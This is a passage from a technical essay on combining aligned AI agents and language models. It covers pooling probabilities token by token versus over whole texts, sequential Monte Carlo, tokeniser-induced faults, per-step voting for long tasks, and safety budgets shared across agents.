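But the guarantee doesn't establish which repair is best. In Kotawala's forecast of the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup, the specialists gave their four sectors probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. Projection subtracts 0.375 from each, leaving 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. This almost removes the first sector from the forecast, although its specialist gave it a substantial chance and may have been the most careful of the four. The multiplying repair that Pettigrew describes would give 0.16, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.28. Both results are coherent, and Pettigrew shows that choosing between them requires a further argument about how to measure distance or how to pool probabilities.

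The choice between repairs also affects Kotawala's estimate of the money at stake. Across 1,770 forecasts with known outcomes, projection improved the payoff of a simulated bettor that split its stake in proportion to the quoted probabilities. The gain was 0.115 on a logarithmic scale, or about 12 per cent per bet. On exclusive outcomes, splitting the stake this way has the same effect as the multiplying repair, so the gain there shows that projection did better than the multiplying repair, rather than that a coherent forecast beat an incoherent one. On the 1,252 forecasts with a single winning outcome, the gain was 0.168 for this bettor but only 0.006, not clearly different from zero, under two other rules that correct incoherent probabilities before betting.

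Keeping linked questions together may be more useful than correcting the answers later. In a separate comparison on the Paleka questions, asking a model for all the probabilities in a set at once cut the squared error by 30 per cent compared with asking for them separately. Projecting the separate answers cut it by only 5.5 per cent. This test involved single models rather than panels, but it suggests that a later correction can recover only part of the accuracy models lose by not seeing related questions together.

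Projection also requires a complete list of the constraints. Kotawala gave this list to the projection program, while the models in the other tests had to work out the constraints from ordinary language. Kotawala acknowledges that this favoured projection. A system could generate the list automatically if its planner sends out questions in a fixed format that records how they are related. If agents exchange free text instead, someone first has to notice that "the rollback script works" and "we can undo the release by Friday" concern the same question, and Kotawala leaves that problem open. A linear pool needs no such list, and for a few important questions its guarantee may well justify asking every agent.

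## Mixing language models token by token

A language model writes a text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far, and a program then picks the next token, often by drawing at random from these probabilities. As *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

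p(y₁y₂…y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁…y_{T−1})

A developer can therefore average two models in two ways. Averaging the probabilities they give to whole texts is a linear pool, so the guarantee for linear pools applies. Averaging their next-token probabilities at every step, with fixed weights, is far more common because a program can do it while generating the text. But multiplying averages gives a different result from averaging products, as in the GDP example, so the two methods produce different texts.

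### Averaging texts and averaging tokens

Suppose a text consists of two letters that have to match. The letters stand for anything that must stay the same throughout a text, such as a variable's name in a program or the method of a proof. At each step, whatever came before, Agent A writes "a" with probability 0.9 and Agent B writes "b" with probability 0.9.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
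| Agent A | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 18% |
| Agent B | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 18% |
| Average of whole texts | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 18% |
| Average at each token | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Averaging whole texts leaves the failure rate at 18 per cent. Averaging at each token with equal weights makes the two letters equally likely at every position, so half the pairs don't match. More reliable agents would not lower this rate. If each agent chose its own letter 99 per cent of the time, it would fail alone in only 2 per cent of cases, but the token-level average would still fail in half of them. The gap also widens with length. With the original agents and ten letters, the average of whole texts gives ten matching letters 35 per cent of the time, and the token-level average does so 0.2 per cent of the time.

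A program can reproduce the average of whole texts one token at a time, but only if it changes the weights as it goes. Under that average, the probability that a text begins with s is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ(s) over the agents, where wᵢ is agent i's starting weight. The probability that it begins with s and continues with the token t is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ(s) × pᵢ(t | s). Dividing the second sum by the first gives the probability of t after s. The result is an average of the agents' next-token probabilities in which

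weight of agent i = wᵢ × pᵢ(text so far) / Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ(text so far)

By Bayes' rule, this weight is the probability that agent i wrote the text so far. After a first letter "a", Agent A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and Agent B's falls to 0.1. The next letter is then "a" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the chance of a mismatch is 18 per cent.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compare the two averages for models that translate text or recognise speech. They note that only the average of whole texts assumes that one model generated every token. Sampling from that average amounts to picking one model at random to write the whole text, so it is as safe as picking at random among the three finished reviews.

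The drawback is that the agents never really combine their abilities. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the expected accuracy of such a pool is exactly the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can't beat the best of them. A developer who wants two models together to outperform either one alone has to combine them another way.

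### Agents that adapt to the text so far

Unlike language models, the agents in the example ignore what has already been written. Suppose instead that each agent starts with its own letter 90 per cent of the time, and then repeats the first letter 90 per cent of the time, whoever wrote it. The agents now agree about what should follow the first letter, so the weights no longer matter at the second step, and the chance of a mismatch is 10 per cent under both kinds of average.

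More generally, suppose that every agent, given any beginning that can still be completed acceptably, never adds a token that makes an acceptable completion impossible. Then a mixture of their next-token probabilities, with any weights, never adds such a token either, so every text it finishes is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to votes on actions.

An agent can be aligned without meeting this condition, because on its own it may never encounter the beginnings that another agent would write. In the database example, Agent A failed this way after Agent B took the first step. A developer who plans to mix agents token by token would have to test each one on beginnings that the others wrote.

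Adaptation is also limited to what the text reveals. The opening lines of a proof may fit two strategies, and a model that continues them can't determine which one the previous model was following. Adaptation probably prevents most crude mismatches, such as switching languages mid-sentence, but it helps less when a later step depends on an unstated plan.

### Multiplying probabilities

A product pool favours texts that are likely under every agent, so it can do better than its best member. For example, two agents may tend to make different kinds of mistakes while both still give a correct answer a fair probability. A product pool can be built from whole texts or from tokens, and again the two pools differ.

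Suppose two agents with equal weights recommend what to do with a software change. Each starts with "Ship" with probability 0.6 and "Wait" with probability 0.4. After "Wait", each always adds "until Monday". After "Ship", one agent adds "to everyone" with probability 0.9 and "to testers" with probability 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities.

| | Ship to everyone | Ship to testers | Wait until Monday |
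|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Second agent | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| Product of whole texts | 24% | 24% | 53% |
| Product at each token | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The token-level product chooses "Ship" 60 per cent of the time because the agents agree about the first word. Each of the two endings that can follow is unlikely under one agent or the other. The text-level product chooses "Wait" more often because "Wait until Monday" is the only recommendation that is fairly likely under both agents.

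Changing the weights can't correct this. If the agents' probabilities for whole texts are averaged, the right next-token probabilities depend only on how likely each agent was to write the text so far and each possible next token. If they are multiplied, the right probabilities also depend on how much the agents agree about everything that could follow. The program would have to multiply each possible next token's score by the overlap between the agents' continuations after it. In this example, the overlap is 1 after "Wait" and √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 after "Ship". For real texts, there are far too many possible continuations to sum over.

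Chan and colleagues showed the difference with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. They generated 200 completions with the token-level product and scored each one under both pools. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", compared with the text-level product. Words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings under either prompt, so the token-level product favors them even though they rarely lead to a physicist who is also an author.

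As a check, they scored the same completions under a third prompt that asked for a favourite "physicist and author". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the text-level product and 0.090 (not distinguishable from zero) with the token-level product. The test used a single pair of prompts on an old model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models, but its cause would apply to any model.

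Even a text-level product can't guarantee coherence. In the matching-letters example, it gives each of the four pairs a probability of 25 per cent, so it still produces a mismatched pair half the time. Agent A gives "aa" 81 per cent and Agent B gives it 1 per cent, and the square root of their product is 9 per cent. Both agents give "ab" 9 per cent, so it gets the same score. A product pool can therefore favour a compromise to which both agents give a low probability over a good text that only one of them is likely to write. It rules out an unacceptable text completely only if at least one agent gives that text a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do.

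### Sequential Monte Carlo

Chan and colleagues approximate the text-level product with *sequential Monte Carlo*, a statistical method that develops many partial texts at once and keeps track of how promising each one is. For a product pool, it works as follows:

1. The program starts with a number of empty texts, each with a weight of 1.
2. It extends every text by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
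3. It multiplies each text's weight by the sum of the agents' combined scores for all possible next tokens, before rescaling them to add up to 1. The sum is 1 if the agents agree completely and smaller the more they disagree.
4. If a few texts hold most of the weight, it discards some of the light ones, copies the heavy ones and makes the weights equal again.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every text is complete, and then draws one with a probability proportional to its weight.

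In the software example, about 60 of 100 partial texts would begin with "Ship". At the second step, the agents' disagreement would reduce the weight of each of these texts to 0.6, for a total of 36. The other 40 would each keep a weight of 1. The probability of "Ship" would then be 36/76, or 47 per cent, as in the text-level product. The weights restore the information that the token-level method loses when it rescales at every step. With more partial texts, the approximation gets closer to the text-level pool.

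In their main tests, Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the same model, using ten partial texts. They tried Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 on five tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the product did worse than the better prompt for all three models. On the other four tasks, it beat the better prompt in eight of 12 cases, and three of the four losses were under one point. For example, it raised Llama's accuracy at writing database queries from 36.9 to 41.9 per cent, but lowered Qwen's on school mathematics from 84.8 to 77.2 per cent. The product did at least as well as averaging in all 15 cases.

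Some of this gain comes from multiplying instead of averaging, and multiplying at the token level would provide that part too. But for Phi-4 on sorting words, the token-level product scored 26.2 per cent, the same as the better prompt alone, while the approximate text-level product scored 28.5 per cent. More generally, the product's accuracy tended to rise as the number of partial texts increased, then level off at about ten.

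These tests mostly measure whether answers are correct. In the task closest to a test of coherence, the model writes a structured data file that must follow a written list of rules. On this task, the product raised Llama's success rate from 86.1 to 88.9 per cent, but the other two models scored slightly lower with the product than with the better of their two prompts.

The method is also slow. On the data-file task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per answer, compared with 1.93 seconds with token-level mixing and 4.62 seconds with ten partial texts. Models that split text into tokens differently from each other have to be mixed byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds per answer.

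### Faults caused by different tokenisers

Differences in how models divide text into tokens can do much more harm if the program combining the models ignores them. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) tested UniTE, an existing method that averages the models' next-token probabilities at every step and picks the most likely token. Alone, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.8 and 72.4 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Combined with UniTE, they solved 59.6 per cent, 15.2 points below InternLM3-8B alone.

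Yun and colleagues trace most of this to *tokenisers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose the pool is writing the name "Sofia" and picks "So" as the first piece. A model whose tokeniser treats "Sofia" as one token has had almost no training on "So" as the start of that name, so its probabilities for the next piece are unreliable. In their example, it produces a garbled character, which becomes part of the text that both models continue. Such errors build up over a long answer, and the models may end up repeating the garbled character.

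Their remedy, called SAFE, mixes the models only at selected points. One model drafts five tokens at a time, and the other checks them. The program averages the two models' probabilities at a token only if the text before it ends at a token boundary for both models and they don't already agree on what comes next. With SAFE, the same two models solved 77.4 per cent of the problems, 2.6 percentage points more than the better model alone, although the program mixed them at fewer than 4 per cent of tokens.

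The 15.2 points are therefore poor evidence about aggregation. Skipping tokens the models agree on doesn't change which token the program picks, so the recovery must come mainly from respecting the token boundaries. SAFE also concentrates the averaged probabilities when they are spread too thinly, but it still reached 76.6 per cent without that feature. The damage also varied between pairs of models, from 1.2 to 29.4 points on the same benchmark.

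A fairer test of aggregation uses models that split text into tokens in nearly the same way. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B split more than 99 per cent of 5,000 common English words identically. Averaging their predictions at every token raised accuracy on MATH500 by 4.2 points over the better model, but lowered it by 5.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the pair scored 80.0 per cent and the models alone scored 85.9 and 82.6 per cent. Choosing one of the two models at random for each GSM8K problem would have given about 84.2 per cent, so something in the token-level mixing made the answers worse.

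That loss may come from solutions that start with one model's method and switch to the other's, as in the example of the matching letters. But Yun and colleagues didn't check the solutions for such switches, and the few remaining differences in tokens could also have contributed. SAFE recovered most of the loss, reaching 84.1 per cent.

### Choosing tokens by their long-run value

Another approach judges each possible token by the text it is likely to lead to. In *Collab*, Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) propose a method that switches between models in this way. They call a model "aligned" if its developers tuned it towards some reward function, a formula that scores texts. This is a looser sense of the word than the one used here. The user supplies a target reward function, which may differ from those of all the models.

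At each step, every model proposes up to ten tokens. For each proposal, the program estimates the reward the finished text would receive if the model that proposed it wrote the rest, then subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model. It adds the highest-scoring token to the text and gives the extended text to all the models for the next step.

Suppose the target reward in the matching-letters example is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, without the penalty. Opening with "a" has an expected reward of 0.9 if Agent A finishes the text, and opening with "b" has the same expected reward if Agent B finishes it. Whichever letter the program picks first, repeating it earns a reward of 1, so the program repeats it as long as some agent proposes it. The mismatches disappear only because the reward function rewards matching. With a reward that ignored matching, the program could still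 produce mismatched pairs.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how far the method's expected reward can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ minⱼ [δⱼ + α × KL(πⱼ, π_ref)] + β × KL(ρ\*, ρ_ref)

Here δⱼ is the largest difference, over all possible texts, between the target reward and the reward that model j's developers tuned it for. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first KL term compares model j's next-token probabilities with the reference model's. The second compares the texts an ideal model would write with those the reference model would write. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties for diverging from the reference model.

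The limit is small if at least one model has nearly the right reward function and the models stay close to the reference. It assumes that each model is optimal for its own reward function, with a penalty for straying from the reference, and that the program knows the long-run values exactly. In practice, the program has to estimate them. The limit depends on how good one model is by itself, so it doesn't prove that switching beats that model, although Chakraborty and colleagues read the theorem as a guarantee of improvement over the best single model.

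The experimental results are better evidence that switching can help. In seven comparisons, each with a pair of models of about seven billion parameters, GPT-4 rated Collab's answers at least as highly as those of either model alone in 55 to 72 per cent of cases. It rated them at least as highly as those from a method that picks the best of several complete answers in 50 to 74 per cent of cases. These figures count ties as successes, so those near 50 per cent show no advantage. In one example, both models answered that 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 equals −10, while Collab correctly answered 0. Switching between two similar models did poorly, so the gains depended on the models being different.

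Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, identify a more basic limit on choosing one model per token. This method comes close to the best possible result if, whatever text has been written so far, at least one model's next token is nearly as good as the ideal choice and the program picks that model. If each choice lowers the score by at most Δ, a text of T tokens loses at most T × Δ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.001 per token could add up to the full range over 1,000 tokens.

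They call this condition *global coverage* and show that without strong assumptions of this kind, picking among the models can't reach the best result. If all the models would make a mistake at the same point, choosing between them doesn't help. The condition must hold for every possible beginning, including those that no single model would have written, so good results from each model alone don't establish it. Their system, FusionRoute, trains an additional model that chooses an expert and adds its own scores to the expert's. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale multiplies the probabilities, so FusionRoute is a token-level product pool with one member trained to correct the others. It did better than other token-level methods on mathematics, programming and following instructions.

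### Lotteries over whole statements

Writing token by token does no harm if the next-token probabilities come from a good distribution over whole texts. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use this fact to write statements on behalf of people who disagree. Each person has an agent, a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The agent's utility for a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement.

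Blair and Larson first list the possible statements and find the lottery over them that maximises *Nash welfare*, the product of the agents' expected utilities. They then turn the lottery into next-token probabilities. A token's probability is the lottery's total probability for statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by its total for all statements that begin with the text so far. They prove that choosing tokens with these probabilities produces each statement with the same probability as the lottery.

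In the matching-letters example, the best lottery gives "aa" and "bb" a probability of one half each. Each agent's expected utility is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.09 for a mismatched pair. The program tosses a coin to pick the first letter, then always repeats it.

The lottery also has a fairness guarantee called the *ex-ante core*. If some of the agents left the group with a share of the probability proportional to their number, they couldn't use it to make one of them better off than under the lottery without making another of them worse off. Agent A, with a share of one half, could get an expected utility of at most 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 by always writing "aa", which is less than the 0.41 it gets from the lottery. The token-level average with equal weights fails this test because it gives each agent an expected utility of only 0.25.

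The guarantee concerns fairness, so it doesn't rule out a contradictory statement that the agents find likely. It also requires a list of every possible statement, and that list grows exponentially with the length of the statements. Blair and Larson tested the guarantee with artificial agents and 81 possible texts, each four tokens long with three options at each step. For longer texts, they suggest choosing among blocks of several tokens. The lottery is then fair relative to the statements that remain, but they prove that there is no limit to how much welfare the group may lose, because the shorter list may omit the statements that everyone likes.

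People usually want a single statement rather than a lottery, so Blair and Larson search for the statement that maximizes the likelihood assigned by the least satisfied agent. Picking the best token at each step tends to produce vague wording, like "a great guy" in the physicist test. Their methods therefore look several tokens ahead or keep several partial statements as candidates.

On three public issues, each statement's score was how surprising it was to the least satisfied agent, so lower was better. The method that kept four partial statements averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four complete statements and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts complete statements and revises them after criticism.

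The search methods have an advantage in this comparison because they optimise the score that the test measures, and they come with no guarantee. The score may also be only a rough guide to what people think. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, a model's probabilities for statements correlated only weakly with the people's own ratings, although the correlation rose when the model saw more of each person's opinion.

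## Choosing or voting on each action in a long task

In a long task, the goal may determine which next actions are good, no matter who took the earlier ones. Agents can then take turns, toss coins or vote on every action without doing harm, provided they all share the goal and can pursue it from any situation the others leave them in.

### When every mixture is optimal

Suppose two agents steer a delivery van to an address three blocks east and three blocks north. Agent A drives east first and then north, and Agent B does the reverse. If a coin toss at each junction decides who steers, the van zigzags but still arrives after six blocks, the shortest possible distance.

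The same is true of any task with a fixed number of steps if all the agents maximise the same expected total reward and each is optimal from every state. A *state* is the situation in which an agent chooses its action. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward that anyone could still earn from state s with t steps left. Taking action a there earns r(s, a) at once and leads to a new state s′, so at best it is worth

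r(s, a) + the expected value of V_{t−1}(s′)

The highest such value over all actions is V_t(s). An agent that is optimal from every state always picks an action with this value, because any other action would earn less, even if the agent acted optimally afterward.

The proof works backwards from the end. With no steps left, the mixture earns zero, which is the maximum possible. Now suppose the mixture earns V_{t−1}(s′) from every state s′ with t − 1 steps left. With t steps left, the chosen agent picks an action of the highest value, and the mixture then earns V_{t−1}(s′) from the next state, for a total of V_t(s). The program may pick the agent at random, in turn or by vote, as long as some agent would have chosen the resulting action. Averaging the agents' actions isn't safe, because if one agent would steer left around an obstacle and another would steer right, the average goes straight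 into it.

Combining agents can go wrong even if each one is optimal from the start of the task. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) points out that an agent's choices in states it never visits don't affect its own results. A flaw like Agent A's in the database example therefore does no harm while the agent works alone.

According to *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026), in endless tasks where later rewards count for less, a policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) is optimal exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state. Recombining optimal policies therefore gives another optimal policy in these tasks too.

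Combining optimal agents step by step is less safe in endless tasks judged by average reward per step. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proves that mixing is harmless if every state can be reached from every other under any policy, but gives a counterexample for other tasks. For example, a task might have two sites, X and Y, where staying earns 1 per step and leaving earns nothing and leads to X or Y at random. Agent A stays at X and leaves Y, and Agent B does the reverse. Each soon reaches the site where it stays, so it averages 1 in the long run, which is optimal. If the program follows B at X and A at Y, it leaves every time and earns nothing. This can't happen in a finite task, because leaving would forfeit a reward and so neither agent's policy would be optimal from every state.

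Agents that are merely good enough have no such guarantee either. In another of Ortner's examples, a process alternates between two states, and an agent can earn 1 or 0 in each. One agent earns 1 only in the first state and the other only in the second, so each averages one half. The combination can average anything from 0 to 1, depending on which agent chooses in each state. If alignment required an average of at least one half, both agents would be aligned, but their combination could still average 0.

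### A risk that the company allows once

Many requirements limit what an agent may do over a whole task. Suppose a company upgrades a live service in two steps and allows at most one restart, because each restart disconnects customers. Agent A's plan is to restart at step 1, and Agent B's is to restart at step 2. Both plans respect the limit. If a fair coin picks the agent at each step, four equally likely things can happen:

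| Agent at step 1 | Agent at step 2 | Restarts with fixed plans | Restarts if agents check a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 |

With fixed plans, the group exceeds the limit a quarter of the time. The average number of restarts is still exactly one, so an auditor who checked only averages would miss the problem.

The last column assumes that the program records each restart and that both agents skip a restart if the record already shows one. This prevents the breach, though which agent uses the allowance still depends on the order in which the coin picks them. The record would not help if B ignored it and kept to its plan. If the upgrade needs a restart to work, the record can also prevent the failure in the third row, provided that A restarts the service at step 2 when the record shows no restart.

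Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, develop this remedy for any limit on the total damage in one run. They add the remaining budget to the state and work out, for every action, the smallest budget that makes it safe:

k\*(s, a) = the maximum, over possible next states s′, of [damage + the minimum over a′ of k\*(s′, a′)]

Here the damage is 1 if the action might cause a unit of damage on the way to s′, and 0 otherwise. Restarting the service needs a budget of 1, and so does an update that does no harm itself but forces a restart later. An agent with no budget left must therefore avoid the update.

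Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget is certain to stay within the limit if and only if it never takes an action that needs more than the remaining budget. This turns a limit on the whole run into a list of permitted actions for each state. Any permitted action leads to a state with at least one permitted action, so agents that always choose from the lists can be mixed in any way without exceeding the limit. *Sauté RL* (2022) uses a similar record of the remaining safety budget to train agents, and one trained agent can work with different starting budgets.

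Language-model agents often see a full transcript of earlier actions, which contains the same information, but they may not respond to it. A developer can test whether they do by giving each agent transcripts in which other agents have already used up the allowance.

### Agents that expect to control the next step

Agents with different goals can get stuck even when they see everything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies groups in which each agent scores every possible action for its own goal and a program picks the action with the highest total score. Suppose the group can complete Agent 1's goal, complete Agent 2's goal, or wait. Completing either goal ends the task and is worth 1 to that goal's agent and nothing to the other. Each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

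Each agent scores waiting at 0.9 because it assumes it will control the next step and complete its goal then. Waiting therefore gets a total of 1.8, while each goal gets 1. The scores are the same at the next step, so the group waits forever, although either agent alone would finish at once. Laroche and colleagues note that adding randomness doesn't help.

Their remedy is for each agent to score actions by what the group will actually do next. If the group would wait forever, waiting is worth nothing, so pursuing either goal scores higher. They show that this method leads to the best policy for the combined goals if every agent is trained on the full state. They have no such guarantee for agents with partial information, although the method did well in their test, a maze game with fruit to collect and ghosts to avoid.

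### A million steps without an error

Voting on each action can also correct mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

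The system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the position from that answer to the next step.

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins the vote with probability

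p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing a task of s steps without error is then this per-step probability raised to the power of s. Suppose p is 99 per cent. Without voting, an error-free run of a million steps is practically impossible. With k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a million times, and the chance of an error-free run is about 36 per cent. With k = 4, that chance is about 99 per cent, and each step takes just over four votes on average instead of three. The k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

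Voting on longer stretches would cost far more, because answers count as the same only if they match on every move. At the same k and p, having each call make 1,000 moves before a vote would multiply the expected cost by about 23,000. That is a strong practical reason to vote on each step, even though voting on complete solutions would avoid mixing parts of different ones.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system made no errors. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. When they kept long answers and repaired bad formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

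One step still took 18 votes. In the published samples of wrong answers, the model misread the largest disk on a peg as the top one. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as votes for the same candidate.

The experiment shows that step-by-step voting can be extremely reliable when the right action depends only on information that every voter receives. It doesn't test whether agents with different plans can work together, because every call used the same model and the same strategy. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested execution and left the harder problem, finding a strategy, for later work.

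### Mistakes that voters share

The error formula assumes that p is the same on every step and that votes are independent. In the simplest case in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), copies of a model are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise answer independently. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, below one half, more votes reduce the error only to ρ × ε. With ε = 5.5 per cent and ρ = 0.12, this limit is about 0.7 per cent per step, so a 100-step task would succeed only about half the time, however many votes the program collected. A million-step run needs both the voting error and the loss from passing information between agents to be close to one in a million per step.

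In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting fails because the votes share the same mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the model was given a winning strategy, and each call made one move from the current position. At n = 13 the puzzle takes only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini failed in all 50 runs, even when the program required a three-vote lead at every step.

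Most steps were easy, but on a few of them the model was wrong more than half the time. When it erred, it had usually chosen a legal move but left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Suppose a model is perfect on 194 steps and right 40 per cent of the time on the remaining one. Its average accuracy is 99.7 per cent, but if the wrong answers agree, more votes make it more likely to fail on the difficult step. The right answer wins that vote 23 per cent of the time with k = 3 and under 2 per cent with k = 10.

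Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), first asks for n separate predictions of the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight steps ahead, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The program keeps only predictions that match the moves already made, and it counts their answers for the disputed step until one leads by three. This table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle:

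| Model | Size n | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11, 12, 13 | 76, 16, 0 | 100, 56, 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 20, 100, 0, 96, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14, 15, 16 | 100, 94, 0 | 84, 96, 60 |

GPT-5.2's results with voting go up and down as the puzzle grows, which is consistent with one or two bad steps, rather than length, deciding the outcome. Starting earlier helps because a model can be reliable about a step when it predicts it from a few moves before. On its hardest step at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50 per cent of the time from the position itself, 74 per cent from one move earlier and 100 per cent from two moves earlier. When Pushkin and Abbé used only predictions from the current position, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76 per cent to zero.

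LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as voting for o4-mini at n = 13, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 at n = 17. At the largest sizes for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, all n first predictions often agreed on a wrong answer, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first predictions to 70.

Discarding suspicious answers might have worked for this puzzle with less computation. Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline didn't do this, and they doubt it would catch systematic errors. But the Hanoi program rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 disks exactly once, and a similar count of checkers would probably have caught the most common mistake here. Different models also found different steps hard, so a mixed panel might do better than copies of one model, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test one.

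### Tasks with many acceptable actions

In ordinary software work, two good commands rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers is impractical. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead had a second model choose among four or eight commands that an agent proposed at each turn. They tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

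With four candidates, the success rate of K2-Horizon, the larger agent, rose from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent, and that of Qwen3.6, the smaller, rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent. With eight candidates, the rates were 76.7 and 55.2 per cent. The runs took 40 to 50 per cent fewer turns, partly because the selector rejected repeats of failed commands, but they used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. Both selectors were stronger models that score above 80 per cent alone in public tests, though those tests used different agent software. The gains therefore don't show that a combination can beat its best member.

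Bhandari and colleagues also prove that a combined system that chooses an action at each turn does at least as well as the agent alone if the selected actions are, on average, at least as good as the agent's own choices. An action's value here is the expected result if the agent continues alone afterward, and the average covers the states that the combined system visits. This condition is weaker than requiring every choice to be optimal, but a selector that judges well on the agent's usual path could still fail it if its choices lead to unfamiliar states.

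Voting once over complete runs isn't always an effective alternative. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over several runs of the same agent improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer in most runs. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40 per cent of the questions unanswered.

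### Conditions for voting on steps

Suppose the state records everything the constraints depend on, including the time left. Each state then has a list of actions that leave the group able to guarantee an acceptable finish by continuing to choose from the lists. If the vote picks a listed action with probability at least 1 − ε at every state the group can reach, a task of s steps ends acceptably with probability at least 1 − s × ε, because the chance of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. A mistake rate of one in 100,000 votes therefore gives at least a 99 per cent chance of success over 1,000 steps.

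The voters can have different plans, but good actions can then split the vote. If two good actions each attract 30 per cent of answers and a bad one attracts 40 per cent, the bad action becomes more likely to win as the number of votes grows. A shared strategy prevents this by making the voters prefer the same good action. A program could also count votes for equivalent actions together, if it can recognise them.

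The error rate also has to hold on the hardest steps and in states that the agents reach only when combined. Meyerson and colleagues could check a random sample of steps in advance because they knew the correct move for every position. For most long tasks, nobody knows the correct action at every step, so a developer would have to replay the group's own runs, collect many votes at the steps where agents disagree, and check a sample of the steps where they all agree.

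## Dividing one task among aligned agents

When agents divide a task, each does one part, and a program or a managing agent puts the parts together. This takes less computation than voting because no two agents do the same work, but there may be no agent responsible for a requirement that applies to the whole task. For example, if a company wants a web page to load within two seconds, four agents can each add a feature that takes one second to load, and the page will take four seconds if the features load one after another.

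### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

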